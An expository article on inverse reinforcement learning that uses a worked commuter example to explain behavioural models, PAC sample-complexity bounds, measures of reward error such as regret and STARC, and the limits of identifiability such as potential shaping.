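# Error bounds and monotone improvement in inverse reinforcement learning

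## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. It represents the agent's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the IRL problem its first formal treatment. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL is related to an older idea in economics, "revealed preference", which means inferring a person's preferences from their choices.

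The best-known early success was in helicopter flight. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how engineers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of a flight from recordings, then used the resulting reward function to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. If the helicopter flies well, it hardly matters for this purpose whether the inferred preferences were really the pilot's. Skalse distinguishes this use from the more demanding one of finding out what a person actually wants. An error bound that is good enough for training a helicopter can be useless for learning what someone wants.

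The demonstrator (many papers say "expert") is the person or agent whose behaviour is observed, and the learner is the system that infers a reward function from that behaviour.

### Markov decision processes

Nearly all the theory models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 ten steps away counts for about 3.5.

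A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the value of a policy is its expected return. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

Learning a separate reward for every state and action is hopeless in a large problem, so most work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

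R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_Kφ_K(s, a)

For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway, miles of local road and the number of left turns, and the unknown weights measure how much she minds each. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature, averaged over the policy's trajectories. The policy's value is the sum of these expectations, each multiplied by its weight. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator's therefore has exactly the same value under the true weights, whatever they are. The learner has to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over a finite number of trajectories, which introduces sampling error.

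### The optimal demonstrator

Arora and Doshi define the inverse problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of perfectly observed trajectories, given an MDP without its reward function. "Best explains" is undefined until the learner adopts a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour.

Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator is optimal and always takes an action with the highest Q. For a finite MDP with rewards attached to states, they proved an exact test of whether a reward vector R fits a policy that always takes action a₁. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets it out, R fits if and only if, for every other action a,

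(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

where P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a and I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the demonstrator's policy. Multiplying it by P_a₁ − P_a compares where a₁ leads, on average, with where a leads. The inequality therefore requires that no one-step switch to another action would take the demonstrator anywhere better. Since it is linear in R, standard linear programming can search for solutions.

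Many reward functions can make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does so for any behaviour, so even unlimited data would not remove the ambiguity. Ng and Russell chose among the solutions with heuristics, preferring small rewards that left a wide gap between the best action and the second best. Requiring optimal behaviour also rules out the true reward function if the person makes a single mistake, such as a driver once taking a road that is worse by her own standards.

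### The soft-optimal demonstrator

The usual repair is to let the demonstrator make mistakes, and to make costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

with the sum running over all available actions a′. This is the soft-optimal or Boltzmann model. The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action (it is an inverse temperature, in the language of physics, and some papers use its reciprocal). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches the optimal demonstrator. In between, each extra unit of Q multiplies the odds of an action by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β = 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a common way of pooling data from people of unequal skill: they share one reward function, and each gets a β fixed in advance according to how suboptimal they are.

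The model entered IRL in several versions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, so that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They chose this distribution because, of the many that match the demonstrator's average feature counts, it has the maximum entropy, meaning that it builds in no preference beyond what the matching requires. Fitting it is the same as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed paths most probable. The formula has no explicit β because multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect.

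Paths and actions can give different answers. Take three equally good routes from home to work, one of which splits off at the first junction while the other two share a road and part later. The path version gives each route a third. The action version, with Q as defined above, sees two equally good options at the first junction, so it gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues counted this against the action version. The two versions agree again if Q comes from "soft" values,

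V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

which credit a state for offering several good options. With β = 1 and a reward of r for every route, the shared road is worth r + log 2, so it attracts two thirds of the traffic, and each of its routes gets a third.

Gleave and Toyer show that when transitions are random, maximising entropy over whole paths biases the model towards actions with uncertain results. Ziebart's later "causal" version counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices, and is equivalent to the 2008 model when transitions are deterministic.

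Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They fitted it to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest. The predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.3% for the action version. This is decent evidence that the model predicts driving, but it can't show that the learned costs were the drivers' real preferences, since nobody knew those.

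### A commuter with two routes

The smallest case that still shows the statistics has one state and two actions. Each day a commuter drives to work by route A or route B. Route A is worth θ = 1 more to her than route B, and she is soft-optimal with β = 1. Today's choice has no effect on tomorrow, so Q is simply the reward, and she takes A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βθ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.731

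The learner knows β, watches for n days and counts k days on route A. The log-likelihood of that record is k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to θ is k − np. The slope is zero when p = k/n, which means that the best-fitting θ is the one whose predicted frequency equals the observed one. Solving for θ gives the estimate

θ̂ = log(k / (n − k))

or the same thing divided by β when β is not 1. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, use this frequency-matching rule for any number of actions. They prove an error guarantee for it even when the demonstrator is still finding out her own rewards, provided that her beliefs about them settle down fast enough.

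The usual approximation to the standard error of θ̂, which comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood, is 1/√(np(1 − p)). At n = 100 that is 1/√(100 × 0.731 × 0.269), or about 0.23. In a hundred days k has a mean of 73.1 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so a record of 69 or 77 days on route A would not be unusual. A record of 69 days gives an estimate of 0.80, and 77 days gives 1.21. Halving the standard error takes four times as many days.

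The approximation is poor for short records. Over five days, she has a 21% chance of taking A every time, in which case n − k is zero and the estimate is infinite.

Her days on route B make the estimate possible. An optimal demonstrator with θ = 1 would take A every day, and the learner could conclude only that θ is not negative. If the learner assumed optimality and then saw 73 days of A and 27 of B, the only value that would fit is θ = 0, since both routes would have to be equally good. Under the soft-optimal model, the learner can infer the size of the preference from the rate of apparent mistakes, but it must know β, because the choices depend only on the product βθ.

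### What a PAC guarantee states

A standard error is an approximation for large n. Most theorems in this field give a stricter guarantee, called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It specifies a number of demonstrations N(ε, δ), the sample complexity, such that with at least that many the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee allows an error of ε because finite data almost never give the exact answer, and a failure probability of δ because the data might be very unrepresentative. For example, our commuter could, by bad luck, take B on most of the first hundred days.

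The probability is over random draws of the demonstrations, so it is not the probability that a particular inferred reward function is correct. It holds only if the behavioural model is correct.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, gives a PAC guarantee for the commuter's choice frequency. The observed frequency k/n is within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ once n ≥ log(2/δ)/(2ε²). For ε = δ = 0.05, this requires 738 days. The large-sample approximation, using the true p, gives about 300. The Hoeffding bound requires more days, but it holds for every possible p and needs no approximation. The number of days is more sensitive to ε than to δ. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises it to 1,659, while halving ε raises it to 2,952.

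With many states, the proof has to control many possible failures at once. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the usual method in one of its steps. Suppose that each state the demonstrator ever visits appears in any one trajectory with probability at least q. Then N independent trajectories all miss a given state with probability at most (1 − q)^N, and they miss at least one of S such states with probability at most S(1 − q)^N. Setting this last bound equal to the allowed failure probability δ and solving for N gives the sample complexity. With 50 states, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 66 trajectories are enough.

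### Why guarantees are wanted

A wrong reward function does the most harm when a system optimises it well. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate this with King Midas, who states his preferences inaccurately to a genie that carries them out exactly as stated. An inferred reward function can also represent preferences inaccurately, and a capable system that maximises it may reach situations that no demonstration covered.

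As early as 2017, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* listed work on how much sampling preference inference needs. Skalse set a much broader goal in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025). He argues that reward optimisation is the only way of directing an AI system that is not capped by existing human skill. Imitating strong chess players yields a strong player, perhaps a slightly superhuman one, but inventing new strategies takes something like reward maximisation. He considers purely empirical testing inadequate for very powerful systems and wants quantitative guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions.

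Skalse asks which reward-learning methods are guaranteed to converge to a good reward function. For those that are, he asks what their sample complexity is and whether PAC-like bounds can be found. For the others, he asks what errors remain in the limit and what harm they could do. He also asks how badly a method fails when its assumptions about the data are false, and how to optimise a reward function safely given only a bound on its error. The question about false assumptions is especially important because Skalse expects every behavioural model of real people to be wrong to some degree, so a guarantee that fails under a small modelling error would be of little use.

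The commuter example shows that a claim of "bounded error that improves with data" leaves open how error is measured, what value the estimate converges to, and how fast it converges. An estimate of 0.5 is only half the true θ, yet it gives the right route every day. If the commuter's real β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the estimate of θ settles on 2 instead of 1, and more observations don't correct this. The standard error of the estimate falls as 1/√n, but that rate comes from a problem with one state and a known β.

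Arora, Doshi and Banerjee claimed in 2018 that IRL improves monotonically, even when part of the behaviour is hidden. Suppose the commuter has taken A on 73 of 100 days, so that the estimate is 0.995. If she takes A on day 101, the estimate moves to 1.008, and if she takes B, it moves to 0.958. Either way, it ends up further from the true value. Anyone who claims monotone improvement therefore has to mean something weaker than "each new observation helps", and has to specify what that is.

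## What counts as an error in an inferred preference

The commuter's record of 69 days out of 100 on route A gave an estimate of 0.80 instead of 1. The learner predicts that she takes A 69% of the time, when the true figure is 73.1%. If it has to pick a route for her, it correctly picks A. The error is 0.2 in the estimate, 0.041 in the predicted probability and zero in the choice of route, and a theorem that bounds one of these errors need not bound the others.

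Below, R is the true reward function and R̂ is the inferred one. J_R(π) is the value of policy π under R, and π̂ is the learner's final policy.

### Distance between reward values

The simplest measure is the largest difference between corresponding entries:

‖R − R̂‖∞ = max |R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)|, over all states and actions

If rewards are weighted sums of features, the learner can compare weights instead, for example by ‖w − ŵ‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences. When every feature lies between 0 and 1, the reward distance is never larger than this weight distance.

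The distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they express the same preferences. If we write the rewards of routes A and B as a pair, (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are only 0.01 apart but favour opposite routes. The rewards (1, 0) and (1000, 0) are 999 apart but express the same preferences, as do (1, 0) and (501, 500). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make the point for any reward function R that isn't indifferent between all policies: multiplying R by a positive constant never changes how it orders policies, while εR and −εR order them in opposite ways however small the positive number ε is. In problems with several steps, other changes to the reward also leave behaviour the same, and the next section covers these.

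A small reward distance does guarantee something. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every policy

|J_R(π) − J_R̂(π)| ≤ ‖R − R̂‖∞ / (1 − γ)

because each step's reward is off by at most the distance, and the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). It follows that if R̂ ranks one policy at least as high as another, the first can be worse under R by at most twice this amount. With γ = 0.9 and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2. The commuter with rewards (0.01, 0) who takes route B every day loses 0.1 in total, which respects the bound. But 0.1 is also all she had to lose. The guarantee is useful only when the stakes are known to be much larger than the reward error.

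### Regret and inverse learning error

Regret is the true reward lost by following the learned policy:

Reg(π̂) = max_π J_R(π) − J_R(π̂)

Normalised regret is regret divided by max J_R − min J_R, the gap between the best and worst policies, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the last example, the regret is only 0.1 but the normalised regret is 1.

A variant appears in Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who take it from earlier work by Choi and Kim. Inverse learning error (ILE) compares values state by state:

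ILE = ‖V^π* − V^π̂‖₁ = Σ_s |V^π*(s) − V^π̂(s)|

where π* is the demonstrator's optimal policy and V^π(s) is the value of following π from state s. Regret averages the same losses over the starting states, so it can never exceed ILE. In the other direction, ILE is at most the regret divided by the probability of the least likely starting state. If each of 100 equally likely starting states loses 0.01, the regret is 0.01 and the ILE is 1. If one state with a starting probability of 0.001 loses 10 and the others lose nothing, the regret is again 0.01 but the ILE is 10. ILE therefore exposes rare disasters that regret averages away, at the price of growing with the number of states.

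The formula depends on π* being optimal. A soft-optimal commuter earns 0.731 a day on average, while a learner that always takes A earns 1. If the formula used the commuter's actual behaviour instead of π*, it would count the learner's improvement of 0.269 as an error.

The two policies can choose different actions even when ILE is low. Arora and colleagues also report the percentage of actions on which the policies agree, and warn that this percentage may not rise as ILE falls, since an MDP can have several optimal policies.

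Low regret also does not mean that the learner has found the right reward function. An estimate of θ̂ = 0.5 has zero regret as long as nothing changes. Suppose route A then gets a toll that costs the commuter 0.7, and the learner is told about it. Her true preference for A falls to 0.3, so she should stay on A, but the learner's estimate falls to −0.2, and the learner switches her to B.

### Distances between behaviours

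If the reward is linear in known features, the learner can compare feature expectations. Writing μ(π) for the list of a policy's feature expectations, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy, the feature gap is ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π̂)‖∞, the largest difference in any one feature. Since J_R(π) = w·μ(π),

|J_R(π_E) − J_R(π̂)| ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π̂)‖∞

A driver's trips average 10 miles of motorway, 3 miles of local road and 4 left turns, and a learned policy averages 10.2, 2.9 and 4.1. If the absolute values of the weights she puts on these three features add up to at most 1, the two policies differ in value by at most 0.2, even if we don't know the weights. Without a limit on the weights, the difference has no bound. For example, a driver who gives each left turn a weight of −1,000 would lose 100 from the extra 0.1 left turns alone.

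The reverse implication fails. If the driver doesn't care about left turns, a policy with 20 of them has a feature gap of 16 but is no worse for her.

The inequality compares the learner with the demonstrator, who may not be optimal, so the regret of π̂ is at most the demonstrator's regret plus the right-hand side. A learner that copies the commuter's frequencies exactly has no feature gap but still loses 0.269 a day compared with always taking A.

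A stricter comparison uses the probabilities P and Q that the demonstrator and the learned model give to each trajectory:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

The KL divergence and the Hellinger distance H both bound the total variation distance TV = ½ Σ |P − Q| from above, since TV ≤ √(KL/2) and TV ≤ √2·H. The difference in value between the two policies is at most TV times the width of the range of possible returns. For one day of the commute, with P = (0.731, 0.269) and Q = (0.69, 0.31), the KL divergence is about 0.0041 and H is about 0.032. Both inequalities give a bound of 0.045 on the difference in value, and the actual difference is 0.041.

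The bound becomes loose over long trajectories. The KL divergence for 100 independent days is 100 times as large, about 0.41, which guarantees only that TV is at most 0.45. For undiscounted returns between 0 and 100, the bound on the difference is therefore 45, while the actual difference is 4.1.

KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose the learned policy Q always takes A. KL(P‖Q) is then infinite, because the commuter sometimes makes a choice to which Q assigns zero probability, while KL(Q‖P) is 0.31. The regret is zero, so a policy can be perfect despite a large divergence. Even a divergence of zero doesn't determine the reward, because behaviour depends only on the product βθ.

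The error in the main theorem of Arora and colleagues is a relative of KL divergence, which they call log-likelihood loss:

LL(w | data) − LL(ŵ | data)

where w is the true weight vector, ŵ the learned one, and LL the log-likelihood of the demonstrations collected so far. For the commuter's 69 days out of 100, the true θ has a log-likelihood of −62.33 and the estimate has −61.91. The loss is −0.42, although the estimate is wrong by 0.2. Nor is this bad luck. A learner that maximises the likelihood exactly, over a set of weights that includes the true ones, always fits its own data at least as well as the truth does, so its loss is never above zero. An upper bound on this quantity therefore can't show that the learned weights are near the true ones. On fresh data the expected loss per day is the KL divergence of 0.0041, which is informative about behaviour.

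### Distance between feasible reward sets

Another approach is to estimate the whole feasible reward set, meaning every reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the true set 𝓡 with the estimated set 𝓡̂ by the Hausdorff distance:

max { sup_{r∈𝓡} inf_{r̂∈𝓡̂} d(r, r̂), sup_{r̂∈𝓡̂} inf_{r∈𝓡} d(r, r̂) }

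Here d is a distance between individual reward functions, such as the largest difference between their entries. The first term is small if every truly feasible reward is close to some reward in the estimated set, and the second is small if every estimated reward is close to some reward in the true set.

Both terms are needed. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an optimal commuter always takes A, so the feasible rewards are all pairs (r_A, r_B) with r_A ≥ r_B. If a learner returned only (0, 0), the second term would be zero because (0, 0) is feasible, but the first would be 1 because the feasible pair (1, −1) is 1 away from (0, 0).

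Metelli and colleagues prove that a guarantee in terms of reward entries carries over to two other choices of d, loosened by a factor proportional to the horizon (the number of steps in the task). These are the difference between optimal action values and the value lost under r by a policy that is optimal for r̂. The guarantee on lost value only ensures that a suitable r̂ exists somewhere in the estimated set, and the learner doesn't know which one it is, so this is not a regret bound. Even a perfectly estimated set contains the uninformative pair (0, 0). Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how a guarantee for the set relates to a guarantee for one reward selected from it.

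The distance can also jump when the estimated transition probabilities change only slightly. In one of their examples, rewards depend only on the state, and the demonstrator chooses an action that leads to state s₊ with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to s₋. The alternative leads to each with probability one half, so her choice implies that s₊ is at least as good as s₋. If the true probability is 0.51 and the learner estimates 0.49, it concludes the opposite, and the two feasible sets are at least 1 apart. The distance stays at least 1 however close the two probabilities come to one half. When rewards may depend freely on state, action and time step, the distance instead shrinks in proportion to the error in the transition probabilities.

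*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a one-sided measure, the largest regret of the truly optimal policy under any reward still in the estimated set. As this regret falls to zero, every remaining reward approaches the true feasible set. Part of the bound on it comes from occupancy measures, which give the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state and action. The paper scales rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, so no entry exceeds 1 and two policies can't differ in value by more than the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancies. The weakness is again that the measure doesn't determine which reward to choose from the set, and a reward that is equal everywhere always stays in it.

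### Comparing how rewards order policies

Skalse and colleagues designed STARC metrics (short for "standardised reward comparison") so that two reward functions have distance zero exactly when they order all policies in the same way. The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace R by a standard representative c(R), which is the same for all reward functions that differ only by additive changes with no effect on the ordering of policies.
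2. Divide c(R) by its size n(c(R)), so that scale no longer matters. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. Measure the distance between the two results with an ordinary norm, or anything equivalent to one up to constant factors.

One choice for the first step fixes any policy π, works out its value V^π under R, and sets

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

where the expectation is over the next state S′. In the commuter's one-state problem, with π choosing at random, this just subtracts the average reward. The pairs (1, 0) and (1000, 0) become (0.5, −0.5) and (500, −500), and dividing by Euclidean length turns both into (0.71, −0.71), so their distance is 0. The pairs (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) end up as (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are 2 apart, the maximum.

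Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant U, which depends on the environment, such that whenever R̂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_R − min J_R) · d(R, R̂)

They also prove a matching lower bound. For some pair of policies that meets the condition, the loss is at least another positive constant L times the same product. A small STARC distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case normalised regret, and any other measure with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The lower bound also implies that the STARC distance is small whenever the plain reward distance, scaled as ‖R − R̂‖∞/(1 − γ), is small compared with max J_R − min J_R.

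"Worst case" here covers every pair of policies, which can be more than a user needs. Suppose three routes have true rewards (2, 1, 0) and inferred rewards (2, 0, 1). Both rank the first route highest, so fully optimising the inferred rewards causes no regret, but the STARC distance, with Euclidean length in both steps, is 1. That distance is justified if the first route closes, because the learner would then choose the third route over the second and lose half of the original range of true rewards.

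Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. They found a correlation of 0.856 between a STARC metric and the regret from full optimisation, while two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, reached 0.778 and 0.782. Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, two reward functions with a true distance of 0 had an estimated distance of about 0.9, although the method still ranked four alternatives in the expected order. I would trust STARC more for proofs than for measurements in large environments.

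### Low training error and high regret

Engineers usually test a learned reward function on data that resemble its training data. With D as the distribution of states and actions in those data, the average error is

E_D |R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)| / (max R − min R)

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that for any ε > 0, some data distributions D permit high regret after optimisation even when this error is below ε. The paper's condition is that some bad policy uses only states and actions whose total probability under D is less than ε. Let R̂ equal the maximum true reward on those states and actions, and the true reward everywhere else. The average error is then below ε, yet the bad policy is optimal for R̂.

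Suppose the commute has a dangerous third route, so that the true rewards are (1, 0, −9), and the routes appear in the data in proportions (0.73, 0.26, 0.01). If the learned reward is correct for the first two routes but slightly above 1 for the third, the average error is only about 1%, but optimising the learned reward selects the dangerous route, with a normalised regret of 1. Spreading the data more evenly doesn't always help, because with 100 equally dangerous routes, at least one must make up 1% or less of the data.

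The paper also proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if D gives every state and action a nonzero probability. The smaller the lowest of these probabilities, the lower the error must be for the guarantee to hold. In the three-route example, normalised regret is at most the average error divided by the smallest share, 0.01, so an average error below 0.1% keeps regret below 10%.

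A common precaution is to penalise the new policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, by maximising J_R̂(π) − λKL(π‖π_ref). Fluri and colleagues find that the mismatch can persist under this kind of regularisation, as the commute example illustrates. In a one-state problem, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(R̂(a)/λ). Suppose π_ref matches the data and λ = 1. The earlier mistake then does little harm, because the dangerous route gets a probability of only 1.2%. But if the learned reward for that route is 11, its probability is 99.6%, while the average error is still only 2%. In general, for an action with reference probability p to dominate the new policy, its reward must be overestimated by roughly λ log(1/p) plus the true reward lost by choosing it. This overestimate adds only about p times its size to the average error, and that contribution vanishes as p shrinks.

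A stronger penalty reduces both the harm from this mistake and the benefit of a correct reward. With λ = 5, the probability of taking the dangerous route falls to 7%, but under the true rewards the policy would take route A only 77% of the time, compared with 88% at λ = 1.

The table sets out what each measure bounds when it is small.

| Measure | What a small value bounds | What it leaves open |
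|---|---|---|
| Reward or weight distance | Absolute regret, up to a factor of 2/(1 − γ) | Whether the preferences are reversed, if little is at stake |
| Regret | True reward lost in the current environment | The reward function itself, and losses after the environment changes |
| Inverse learning error | Loss from every state, and so regret | The same as regret |
| Feature gap | Difference in value from the demonstrator, if rewards are linear with bounded weights | The demonstrator's own regret, and which weights are right |
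| KL or Hellinger distance | Difference in value from the demonstrator, if returns are bounded | The demonstrator's own regret, and rewards that predict the same behaviour |
| Log-likelihood loss on the learner's own data | How much better the true weights fit those data | Distance from the true weights, and performance on new data |
| Hausdorff distance between feasible sets | Distance from each feasible reward to its nearest match in the other set | Which reward in the set is the true one |
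| STARC distance | Normalised regret for every pair of policies in one environment | Other environments, and the size of the constants |
| Average error on training data | Regret, if the error is small compared with the rarest state and action | Anything the data rarely or never cover |

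## What no amount of behaviour can settle

More demonstrations can't reduce some errors below a fixed minimum. Suppose two reward functions a distance D apart make the demonstrator behave identically, so her demonstrations have the same distribution whichever is true. Any estimate is at least D/2 from one of them. For at least one of them, then, the learner's error is at least D/2 with probability at least one half, however many demonstrations it sees. So no PAC guarantee can hold for both reward functions with ε below D/2 and δ below one half.

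Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data would determine the reward function. It depends on the behavioural model, and whether the remaining ambiguity does harm depends on what the reward will be used for.

### Optimal demonstrators

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything an optimal demonstrator does. Requiring her behaviour to be the only optimal one excludes this reward but helps little, because it still allows a reward of 1 for the action she chooses in each state and 0 for every other action. Such a reward can be built for any deterministic policy, since only that policy earns the maximum at every step. If she always drives by route A, this reward amounts to her liking route A and leaves open whether she cares about time, scenery or left turns.

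### Potential shaping

Tasks with more than one step have a subtler ambiguity. Suppose the commuter can drive straight from home to work, which is worth 5 to her, or go via a café. The road to the café is worth −1 and the road from the café to work is worth 6. With γ = 0.9, the detour has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4.

Now give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, with Φ = 0 at work, where the trip ends. Change the rewards to

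R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

with the sum running over next states s′. If Φ is 0 at home and 10 at the café, the direct road is still worth 5, but the road to the café is now worth −1 + 9 = 8 and the road onwards is worth 6 − 10 = −4. The return of the detour is 8 + 0.9 × (−4) = 4.4, as before. In the first version the trip to the café is a chore with a pleasant second half, and in the second it is a treat followed by a chore. A soft-optimal commuter with β = 1 drives straight to work 65% of the time in both.

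This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It works because the potential added on arriving in a state, once discounted, cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every route. If Φ were 2 at home, both returns would fall by 2.

### What a soft-optimal demonstrator reveals

For soft-optimal demonstrators whose Q comes from soft values, potential shaping is the only ambiguity, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved. Suppose the learner knows the transition probabilities, γ, β and the demonstrator's exact policy π, which gives every action some probability. Then for any function v of the state, exactly one reward function produces π and has v as its soft value function:

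R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

The formula comes from equating two expressions for Q. A soft-optimal policy satisfies π = exp(β(Q − V)), so Q = V + (1/β) log π, and Q is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Behaviour does not constrain v. A problem with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n numbers remain free. In the café example, the learner must infer three rewards from one probability.

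Since v can be arbitrarily large, the lower bound on the error in plain reward distance is infinite unless the learner can bound the rewards in advance. For regret or the STARC distance, the lower bound is zero if the environment stays the same, because shaping never changes how a reward function orders policies.

With a single state, v can only add a constant to both routes, so the original commuter's preference θ can be identified if β is known. If β is unknown, only the product βθ can be identified. Her 73.1% on route A fits a careful driver with β = 2 and a mild preference of 0.5, but it also fits a careless driver with β = 0.1 and a strong preference of 10. If the learner knows only that β lies between 0.5 and 2, θ can be anything from 0.5 to 2, and no estimate can guarantee an error below 0.75. If the sign of β is also unknown, a strong preference for A can't be distinguished from a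 dislike of A combined with a habit of choosing what she dislikes.

### Ambiguity by source of data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what other kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. They let rewards depend on the next state too, which adds another ambiguity. If an action can lead to either of two states, raising the reward for reaching one and lowering it for the other doesn't change behaviour as long as the action's average reward stays the same. The table gives their results for unlimited data in one known environment, assuming β is known for the noisy sources.

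| What the learner observes | What remains open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| A soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping, and how rewards are divided among next states |
| Trajectories from a soft-optimal policy | The same, plus all rewards for transitions she can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of trajectory | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |
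| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of any two pieces of trajectory | At least the overall scale and the rewards for impossible transitions, and in some environments much more |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the mistakes, like the commuter's days on route B, show the size of a difference as well as its direction.

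An ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that the data can't tell apart lead to the same result. By this test, Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the learner collected the data. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. If three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3, a coin flip between the worst and the best is better on average than a certain 1. If the best outcome is worth only 1.5, the certain 1 is better, but the ranking is the same.

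The first row of the table depends on the strong assumption that the demonstrator uses every optimal action. A reward of zero makes every action optimal, so under this assumption it fits only a demonstrator who uses every available action. Real demonstrators may favour one of several equally good actions, and then a reward of zero fits their behaviour too.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the city reroutes the café road so that it leads straight to work. Under the commuter's true rewards, the detour is worth −1 and the direct road is worth 5. A learner that had settled on the shaped rewards would always have made perfect predictions on the old roads. But under the shaped rewards the detour is worth 8, so the learner takes it and gets 6 less true reward than the direct road would have given.

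Rewards that depend on the next state can fail after a much smaller change. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward function can fit the old environment perfectly and still have any average value in the new one, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. For example, suppose an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.5, and the learned rewards for reaching them are 1,000 and −1,000. These average to zero, but if the first probability rises to 0.51, the average rises to 20. If the learner knew that no reward exceeds 1 in size, the average could change by at most 0.02. The result therefore requires that rewards can be arbitrarily large, as well as that they can depend on the next state.

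### Learning from two environments

The same change of roads that exposes the wrong reward can also help to find the right one. With β = 1, the log-odds of the detour against the direct road on the old roads are

R(to café) + 0.9 R(from café) − R(direct) = −0.6

On the new roads, the log-odds are R(to café) − R(direct) = −6. Subtracting these from the log-odds on the old roads shows that R(from café) = 6. The rewards are then known up to a constant added to both roads out of home, which has no effect because she leaves home exactly once. Observing a second commuter on the old roads, with the same rewards but γ = 0.5, would also determine R(from café), since her log-odds are −3 and the difference of 2.4 between the two commuters equals 0.4 R(from café).

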